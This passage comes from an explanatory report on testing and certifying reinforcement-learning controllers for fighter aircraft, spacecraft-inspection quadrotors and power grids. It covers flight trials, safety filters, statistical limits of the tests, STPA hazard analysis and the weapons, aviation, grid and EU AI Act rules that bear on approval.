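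In the next project, HAVE HEAT, an agent on the X-62A received real sensor data from an infrared search-and-track pod and flew intercepts against a crewed T-38 jet in April 2026. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. This was an advance because earlier tests relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) notes. In 2025, Search had listed real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the conditions that the X-62A flights did not cover.

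As far as the published accounts show, HAVE HEAT addressed only the first of these. The accounts do not state whether the T-38 tried to evade, how many attempts failed, how often a pilot took over or how the agent learned. The sensor data are classified, which makes independent checks harder. If the agent attempted exactly 27 intercepts and succeeded in all of them, the failure rate in similar conditions would be below about 10.5%, at 95% confidence. If the 27 are only the successful attempts, they do not give an upper limit on the failure rate.

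A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* mentions the test but does not describe the rules or report results.

Lockheed Martin had earlier flown an agent on an L-29 jet trainer against a virtual opponent. According to Lockheed Martin, the agent commanded only heading, speed and altitude, and each flight included eight test cases. Such an interface leaves a conventional controller to stabilise the aircraft, so the learned behaviour depends less on how accurately the simulator models fast motions.

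### Standard fighters under AI control

The X-62A is a unique research aircraft, whereas the VENOM programme converts standard F-16s into test aircraft for AI agents. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the first modified aircraft began piloted flights in June 2026 to check the new equipment, and that tests with an agent in control began about a month later. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can use a switch to change between human and AI control.

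DARPA (2026) stresses that the conversion leaves the F-16's core software unchanged, which makes it easier to use more aircraft. The announcement provides evidence about the equipment rather than the policy. DARPA does not say what the agent's task is beyond controlling the flight.

The table summarises the American fighter tests.

| Tests | Task | Training method | Published amount | Pilot takeovers |
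|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, December 2022 to September 2023 | Dogfights | Reinforcement learning for at least one agent | 21 flights | None in the dogfights |
| HAVE REMY, autumn 2025 | Evading simulated missiles | Randomised simulation, algorithm not named | About 6 flights, over 100 test points | None, according to a report of the developer's briefing |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Intercepting a T-38 | Not named | 8 flights, 27 intercepts | Not published |
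| VENOM, from mid-2026 | Controlling a converted F-16 | Not named | Not published | Not published |

In May and June 2025, Saab tested Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, in air combat beyond visual range. The agent flew on the Gripen E, an operational fighter. The companies reported three flights with a safety pilot on board. In the third, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

In November 2026, Saab announced that it had also flown its own agents in the same kind of combat. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that these agents accumulated millions of simulated flight hours and learned from continuous evaluation against set objectives. Saab mentions only "various AI techniques", though the training sounds like reinforcement learning. It did not say how many flights or interventions there were, or describe the opponents. Saab says the trials validated the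 capability under real flight conditions, but outsiders cannot assess that claim without those figures.

### Smaller aircraft, fuller reports

Researchers who work with small aircraft often publish more about what went wrong. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small interceptor whose learned controller performed poorly in its first real flights. The researchers could not tell whether the policy had failed to transfer or the system that located the target was too inaccurate. To remove the perception problem, they replaced the target with a virtual one, then flew six engagements with it stationary and eight with it moving. They concluded that the controller itself had transferred successfully.

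These tests also revealed two differences from the simulator. The policy had trained with measurements arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but in earlier flights they arrived only 10 to 20 times a second. In training, each engagement ended when the interceptor reached the target. In flight, the interceptor passed through the virtual target and kept going, and in three of the six stationary engagements it then turned aggressively to bring the target back into view. The policy had never had to learn what to do after an interception, a fault that would not show in a real collision but might after a near miss.

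In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested learned controllers together with a safety filter. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the research. The task was to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect 99 points on its surface while using little fuel. The researchers trained the networks in simulation with proximal policy optimisation, without enforcing the safety limits. Even in simulation, the four networks they chose for laboratory tests completed the task in only 40% to 93% of runs.

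Quadrotors in a caged laboratory then imitated the spacecraft, usually at a scale of 65 to 1. The filter used six control barrier functions. One limits the speed towards the other spacecraft to

v ≤ √(2a(d − 10))

where d is the distance in metres between the two centres and a is the maximum acceleration, 0.078 m/s². This is the same braking calculation as for the diving aircraft. Another limits the total speed to 0.2 + 0.00205d metres per second. At the starting distance of 48.5 metres, the first rule allows an approach at 2.45 metres per second, but the second allows only 0.30. This helps explain why the filter intervened often to enforce speed limits. With the filter on, the spacecraft missed some inspection points but used less fuel.

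The researchers ran six experiments in which the controllers read only the simulated spacecraft's position. The quadrotor followed the simulated path, so its errors could not affect the controllers' decisions. This setup is useful for showing the manoeuvre, but it barely tests transfer.

In three further runs, cameras measured the quadrotor's real position and fed it back to the controllers. Two runs used a learned network, one with the spacecraft filter and one without. In both, noisy measurements disturbed the quadrotor's path and it drifted towards a laboratory wall. A separate filter designed for the quadrotors then intervened to prevent a collision. The spacecraft filter could not have done this, because its constraints did not include the wall.

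In the third run, the researchers replaced the network with a conventional controller designed to steer towards a collision. The filter held the spacecraft near the 10-metre boundary, but both the simulated and measured positions crossed it. The filter prevented a complete failure but did not enforce the hard constraint. Dunlap and colleagues propose barrier functions that allow for disturbances. They expect minor improvements to assure safety in all scenarios, but have not yet tested those improvements.

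### Trials on power grids

Grid trials can differ widely in how much authority they give a policy. The policy may calculate commands that nobody carries out, advise an operator who makes the decision, or operate equipment directly. Only direct operation tests how the policy and the grid behave together over time.

Ruisheng Diao and colleagues described an early control-room trial in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (2020). They installed a prototype in the control centre of the Jiangsu Electric Power Company in China, where it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. The policy, trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm soft actor-critic, chose commands to correct voltages and reduce losses without overloading lines. The researchers evaluated the policy in numerical studies on snapshots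 of the actual grid.

Real grid snapshots test a policy more rigorously than simulated data because they contain load patterns and measurement errors that a simulator may omit. But each snapshot also reflects the actions of the operators and controllers already running the grid. If the policy's commands do not change the next snapshot, its mistakes cannot accumulate as they could if it controlled the grid directly.

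The European transmission operator TenneT has tested GridOptions, a tool that suggests topology changes to relieve congestion expected the next day. Jan Viebahn and colleagues described it in 2024. Planners have time to check each suggestion before anyone switches a line, which removes much of the danger but also limits what the trial can show. Nobody observes the effects of suggestions the planners reject, and if they accept only those they consider safe, good results may be due as much to their judgement as to the tool.

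The German utility Stadtwerk am See worked with three research institutes on prototype AI-based controllers for low-voltage networks, where direct control might be easier to try because an error affects fewer customers. The project used data from an industrial estate in Friedrichshafen. NS Energy reports that the partners successfully simulated grid control, so the published result is still a simulation on real data. The report does not state whether the controllers used reinforcement learning.

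The project also found that many German distribution operators know little about the state of individual lines, so they would have to install measuring equipment before a learned controller could work. Manuela Linke, who led the related AI4Grids project, thinks data collection and IT security may be bigger practical problems than the quality of the algorithm.

Researchers in this field also describe deployment as a future step. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (2025), list uncertain dynamics, long-term objectives and strict physical constraints among the obstacles to it. They add that operators will not accept decisions they cannot understand. Their tests used a simulated grid with six substations, where the training program repeatedly returned the policy to situations in which it had made unsafe choices. This improved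 both safety and performance, but researchers cannot restart dangerous situations at will on a live grid.

None of these projects documents a learned policy in continuous, direct control of a transmission grid. An operator may have run such a trial without publishing it, but published grid trials are well behind flight tests, in which policies have repeatedly controlled aircraft for whole manoeuvres. One reason may be that a flight test puts one aircraft at risk, with a pilot ready to take over, whereas a large grid has no duplicate to test on and its customers remain connected during the test.

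### How much the demonstrations prove

The flights show that agents trained in simulation can control a real fighter at the speeds, loads and distances that the teams tried. They provide much less information about rare failures. A fault that causes an accident once in 1,000 flights has only a 2% chance of appearing in 21 flights, and less than 1% in eight.

Combining test results helps only if they come from the same system. If all of HAVE REMY's 100 or so test points were independent and free of failures, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 3%. But those points were divided among at least five agents. With 20 points each, the bound for any one agent would be about 14%. ACE has the same problem because its software changed frequently.

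A safety pilot also makes failures harder to count. If the pilot takes control early, nobody learns whether the agent would have recovered. Counting every takeover as a failure may overstate the risk, but counting only accidents understates it because the pilot prevents some of them. Engineers can replay the situation in a simulator to see what the agent would have done, but the answer depends on the simulator that the flight was meant to check.

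Most of the accounts come from organisations that developed or funded the agents. They may still be accurate, and the Test Pilot School has its own reason to find dangerous behaviour because its crews are on board. However, developers choose which agents fly and which results to release. HAVE REMY sensibly reduced dozens of agents to a handful before the first flight, so its results describe the best agents rather than the typical product of the training method.

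Performance claims need particular care when no test is reported to support them. Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone in April 2024 that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of engagements. Measuring a loss rate of one in 1,000 takes thousands of fights, and the X-62A had made only a few dozen AI-controlled flights by then, so the figure almost certainly comes from simulation. Tseng also said that the agent would never perform worse than this, but retraining can make a policy worse in situations the new training data do not cover.

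## From separate guarantees to a safety case

A filter, a proof and a flight test each support a narrow claim, for example that a modelled aircraft stays above its altitude floor. Whoever approves a controller needs a broader claim. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers write such cases in British defence procurement, nuclear power and railways. They divide the claim that the system is safe into smaller claims, until a test, proof or inspection can support each one. A case for a daytime test with a pilot on board does not cover a combat mission.

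### The premises of the argument

For a learned policy whose commands pass through a safety filter, the argument needs six premises:

1. The filter's model predicts the system's response to within a known error.
2. The sensors measure the state to within a known error.
3. A safe action exists in every state the system can reach.
4. The filter finds that action in time.
5. The system operates only in conditions that engineers have analysed and tested.
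6. The limits that the filter enforces cover every important hazard.

If all six hold, the system is safe whatever the network proposes. A proof about the network helps by making dangerous proposals rarer, though it is not one of the six. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous proposal in one run out of 100, and the filter fails to stop one such proposal in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, one run in 100,000 ends in an accident. But if a sensor fault that gives wrong readings to both the policy and the filter causes an accident in one run out of 10,000, the total is about 11 in 100,000, with 10 of those due to the shared fault. Adding a proof or a second filter that relies on the same sensor would barely change this figure.

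The first premise failed for the load limit in the Guardrails flights. An engineer can add a safety margin, but must know how large the model's error can be to size it. If 300 independent comparisons between prediction and measurement all fall within the assumed bound, the 3/n rule still allows larger errors in up to 1% of decisions. At ten decisions a second, that could mean one larger error every ten seconds on average. Most of these errors would be harmless far from a limit, but a policy trained with a filter may spend much of its time near a limit. The safety case therefore needs measurements taken near the limits, and new measurements after any change to the aircraft or grid.

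Margins can also cover small sensor errors. If two aircraft each report their position to within 5 metres, the distance between them may be wrong by 10 metres. A report that is 0.2 seconds old adds another 10 metres when they approach each other at 50 metres per second. A margin of 20 metres covers both errors, but not a complete sensor failure or false signals from an enemy. Engineers usually add a second sensor of a different kind, since a jammer that blocks one satellite receiver will probably block two. They then need evidence of how often both sensors fail together. If each fails in one hour out of 1,000 and the failures are independent, they coincide in one hour out of a million, which is too rare to confirm by testing.

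Control invariance guarantees that a safe action exists, but designers often prove it for one limit at a time, and an action that satisfies one limit may violate another. For an aircraft, designers can check all the limits together by simulating a backup manoeuvre. A grid operator would have to show that a last resort such as load shedding works in time after every listed contingency. Nobody seems to have published such a result for a learned controller on a large grid.

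A filter can also take too long to find a safe action. An iterative solver may need more steps when several limits apply at once, which is when a delay is most dangerous. Designers can cap the number of steps and keep a safe command ready in case the solver runs out of time. The relevant evidence is the longest computing time on the flight computer with all its other programs running, not an average measured on a desktop computer.

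Military users are especially likely to face untested conditions, because an enemy will try to create them. A safety case can restrict where and when the policy may operate, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs can hand control to a fallback. Both depend on recognising the change in time. The engineer therefore needs to know how often the detector misses harmful conditions, preferably from tests chosen by someone other than its designers.

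The last premise is the hardest to support, because a proof covers only the limits that someone has written down. For example, the filter for the spacecraft controllers had no constraint for the laboratory wall. The best available support is a systematic search for hazards, followed by a record of incidents and near misses to check whether the search missed any.

### Searching for hazards with STPA

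*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one such search. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The analysts proceed in five steps:

1. They list the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what sends each command and what feedback returns.
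3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. It may be given in the wrong situation, missing when needed, too early or late, or applied for too long or too short a time.
4. They look for scenarios that could cause each of these *unsafe control actions*.
5. They write requirements to prevent the scenarios or limit their effects.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test used to identify requirements before building the system. A neural network trained by proximal policy optimisation would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter based on control barrier functions would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a geofence. The wingman would be either the X-62A or a modified Learjet, with a safety pilot on board.

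The hazard analysis started with five losses: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure of the mission. It derived six hazards from these. The aircraft might come too close to another aircraft or the ground, lose control, leave its permitted airspace, manoeuvre too aggressively, fail to store its data, or fail to carry out the planned operations. The hazard of aggressive manoeuvring includes harm to the safety pilot. In the later HAVE REMY tests, an agent lifted its crew out of their seats.

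In the control structure, the network sends its command to the filter, which passes the original or a corrected version to a control selector. The selector sends either this command or the safety pilot's to the aircraft. A separate monitor tracks quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, and switches control to the pilot if one exceeds its limit. The table lists some of the unsafe control actions the researchers found.

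| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network sends no command | A fault in the network component | Output a default value and notify the pilot |
| The filter sends an unsafe speed command | It uses feet per second but the selector expects knots | Use the selector's units and format |
| The filter sends its command too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the slot |
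| The filter sends no safe command | Someone switched it back on after the aircraft had already crossed a limit | Warn the crew before they switch it on |
| The aircraft reports a wrong position | A sensor error | The pilot compares the instruments with the view outside |
| The pilot takes control too early | The pilot does not know the automatic limits well | Explain the limits before every test |

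The error in units shows why checking each component separately is not enough. A filter could correctly calculate a safe speed of 500 feet per second and send only the number 500. If the selector treats the number as knots, it commands a speed 69% too high, even if the network and the filter's mathematics contain no errors.

Hobbs and colleagues derived 38 requirements from the first five signals inside the wingman. By a simple count, only two of these concern what the network must learn. One requires training it with penalties for approaching limits or with the filter in place, and the other requires it to tolerate noise and missing data. The rest concern clocks, alarms, redundant connections, data recording and the crew. The analysis also showed that the original control structure lacked several feedback signals. For example, the crew may need to enter a new geofence during the flight,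 so the interface must check that the aircraft is far enough from the new boundary for the filter to keep it inside.

It also identified hazards that the filter does not cover. The lead aircraft's jet wash could make the wingman lose control, but Hobbs and colleagues left it out of the filter and treated it as a soft constraint, to be included in training and monitored by the safety pilot. The jet wash exclusion zone extends 50 feet from the lead's path over the previous 60 seconds. The pilot is also the only independent check on position, because the network, filter and monitor all receive the same data from the aircraft. An uncrewed version would lose both of the pilot's checks, so its safety case would need new evidence on jet wash and position.

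The planned test avoids many other problems by restricting the conditions. The aircraft would fly only in daylight and clear weather, with no enemy and no other traffic nearby except a camera aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the pilots or ground crew would notice if these conditions changed. That assumption is reasonable for a planned test but would be hard to justify in combat.

STPA does not guarantee a complete list, and its requirements are only as precise as the analysts make them. One requirement is that the signal to the airframe be "as reliable as practical", which cannot be tested until someone chooses a number. The researchers describe the requirements as early work and say that acceptable rates of missed interventions and false alarms still have to be set. They plan to use the results in an assurance case, a similar structured argument.

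### STPA for learned behaviour

The Have Leash analysis treats the network as a single component. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to examine what a policy does within such a component. They divide a mission into phases, test the trained policy in each, and vary conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delay to find out when it fails. They then use these failures to change the training or limit where the policy may operate. The US Army funded the research under a programme on machine learning in armaments.

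Their case study is a simulated delivery drone that flies through a forest. They trained it for 20 million steps with proximal policy optimisation, then tested how well it flew around a single tree. The rules required it to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles.

| Wind speed (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The researchers attribute most failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong size. In the 9 m/s wind, some manoeuvres were too weak and others too strong.

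Senczyszyn and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the policy is safe to deploy around similar obstacles in winds of up to 4.5 m/s. Even without wind, the drone came closer to the single tree than the permitted 0.25 metres, although it always got past. They had listed coming too close as a hazard, and under STPA a hazard is a condition that leads to a loss in the worst case. The sample is also small. If the 95% success rate represents 19 of 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence.

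The case study is more useful for showing where to look for failures. It revealed the effect of wind, which a test in calm air would have missed, and violations of minimum distance that a success rate alone would not have shown. The researchers then added stronger winds to the training and a penalty for flying too close. They do not report whether the retrained policy did better, and the penalty makes the minimum distance only a soft constraint, which the policy can still violate.

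The method lists eight kinds of disturbance. Testing five levels of each in every combination would produce about 390,000 combinations, and running each combination 20 times would take 7.8 million simulations for a single phase of the mission. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore propose concentrating on the most important combinations. They acknowledge that the method can miss rare failures and depends on an accurate simulator.

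### Rules for autonomous weapons

A safety case also has to satisfy whoever can authorise the system. The main American policy for weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers semi-autonomous weapons and those that can select and engage targets without further human input, but excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a learned autopilot on an unarmed drone.

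Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Exceptions include some supervised defences against incoming attacks, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that, under this requirement, a person must decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon can then operate without a human in the loop.

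The table compares some of the directive's other requirements with what learned controllers can do today.

| Requirement | Can a learned controller meet it? |
|---|---|
| Complete an engagement within the intended time and area, or stop or ask the operator | Largely, because a timer and a geofence filter can enforce it if the position data are reliable |
| Give operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Yes, since this does not depend on how the controller learned |
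| Test changes to make sure that critical safety features still work | Yes, though frequent retraining makes this expensive |
| Allow reprogramming fast enough to correct unintended behaviour | Possibly, but proofs about the old network do not cover the new one |
| Use technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain | Only partly, because they can inspect the filter and the logs but not easily explain the network's choices |
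| Function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries | Not shown publicly, since the results of the live dogfights remain secret |

Quick reprogramming conflicts with thorough testing. Engineers retrained the ACE agents daily, which suited an experiment with a safety pilot. An approved weapon needs another senior review if a substantial change to its algorithms goes beyond the earlier approval. Keeping the filter separate from the network reduces the work, because the filter's proof still applies after the network changes. Engineers would still have to check how the new policy behaves with the filter.

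The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it sets no maximum failure rate. A developer can therefore meet every procedural requirement without knowing how much statistical evidence will be enough.

These rules are under revision. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Any update may have changed the 2023 requirements described here. Congress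 must be notified of changes within 30 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains, and must also be told about waivers.

The memorandum also calls for contracts that prevent any company from disabling or materially modifying an AI system that national security agencies use. This could affect a safety case that relies on the developer to correct a faulty policy, because the government would need either its own staff to make the correction or a procedure for authorising the developer to make it.

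Congress may define human judgment more precisely. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal to require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, fail-safe manual control, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. Recording a neural network's logic is harder than recording its inputs and outputs, which is easy, because the network's weights don't show an investigator why it selected a target.

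### Aviation and grid standards

Civil aviation guidance is more detailed but does not yet fit reinforcement learning well. In the second edition of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, measure how well the model handles new data and monitor it in use. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE, known as ARP6983 and ED-324, is narrower still and initially covers only supervised learning completed before the system enters service.

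The gap exists partly because these methods start from a data set that an engineer can inspect before training. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own data as it explores, and the data change as the policy does. A developer could record a finished policy's decisions and train a second network to copy them by supervised learning. The second network would fit the methods' scope better, but its training data would include the first policy's mistakes as correct answers.

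The filter is easier to get approved because engineers can develop and test it as conventional software. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to use run-time assurance to bound the behaviour of a complex aircraft function. The safety case can then rely mainly on the monitor and backup, provided that they work in every situation where the network might fail. Military aircraft have their own certification authorities, which can draw on civil standards.

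Grid reliability standards mostly regulate the operator's results and procedures, whatever software is in use. North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standards require transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and to staff their control rooms with certified people. Each limit that protects against instability or cascading outages has a set time, at most 30 minutes, for which the grid may exceed it. With five-minute steps, that is at most six consecutive steps. A filter can enforce this kind of time-limited hard constraint if it has an effective action available.

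A learned policy can work within these rules as an adviser, with the operator's usual software checking each suggestion. At the solver speed given earlier, checking 200 contingencies after one proposed action would take 4.6 seconds. These checks would also help a European operator meet the N-1 criterion. Direct control is harder to justify, because the operator remains responsible for the results and neither set of rules specifies how much evidence is required for a neural network.

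The EU's AI Act adds duties for the technology itself. It classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. It is not always clear whether a grid policy counts as a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, but its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to function. A policy for emergency load shedding is therefore more likely to qualify than one that only reduces energy losses.

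Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, document its design, keep logs and test it. They can meet these duties for a learned policy with ordinary engineering work. The Act also accepts backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, which suits a policy with a filter. The duty to use sufficiently representative training data is harder to meet, because a simulator generates most of the data and the developer has to show that the simulator resembles the real grid. Human oversight is also difficult in frequency control, where a person cannot review each command within seconds. The operator could set limits in advance and stop the controller, but would often be too late to correct a single bad decision.

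For critical infrastructure, the Act generally lets developers assess their own compliance without outside approval. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A controller built only for microgrids on military bases would therefore be exempt, but a version sold to a town would have to comply if it served as a safety component.
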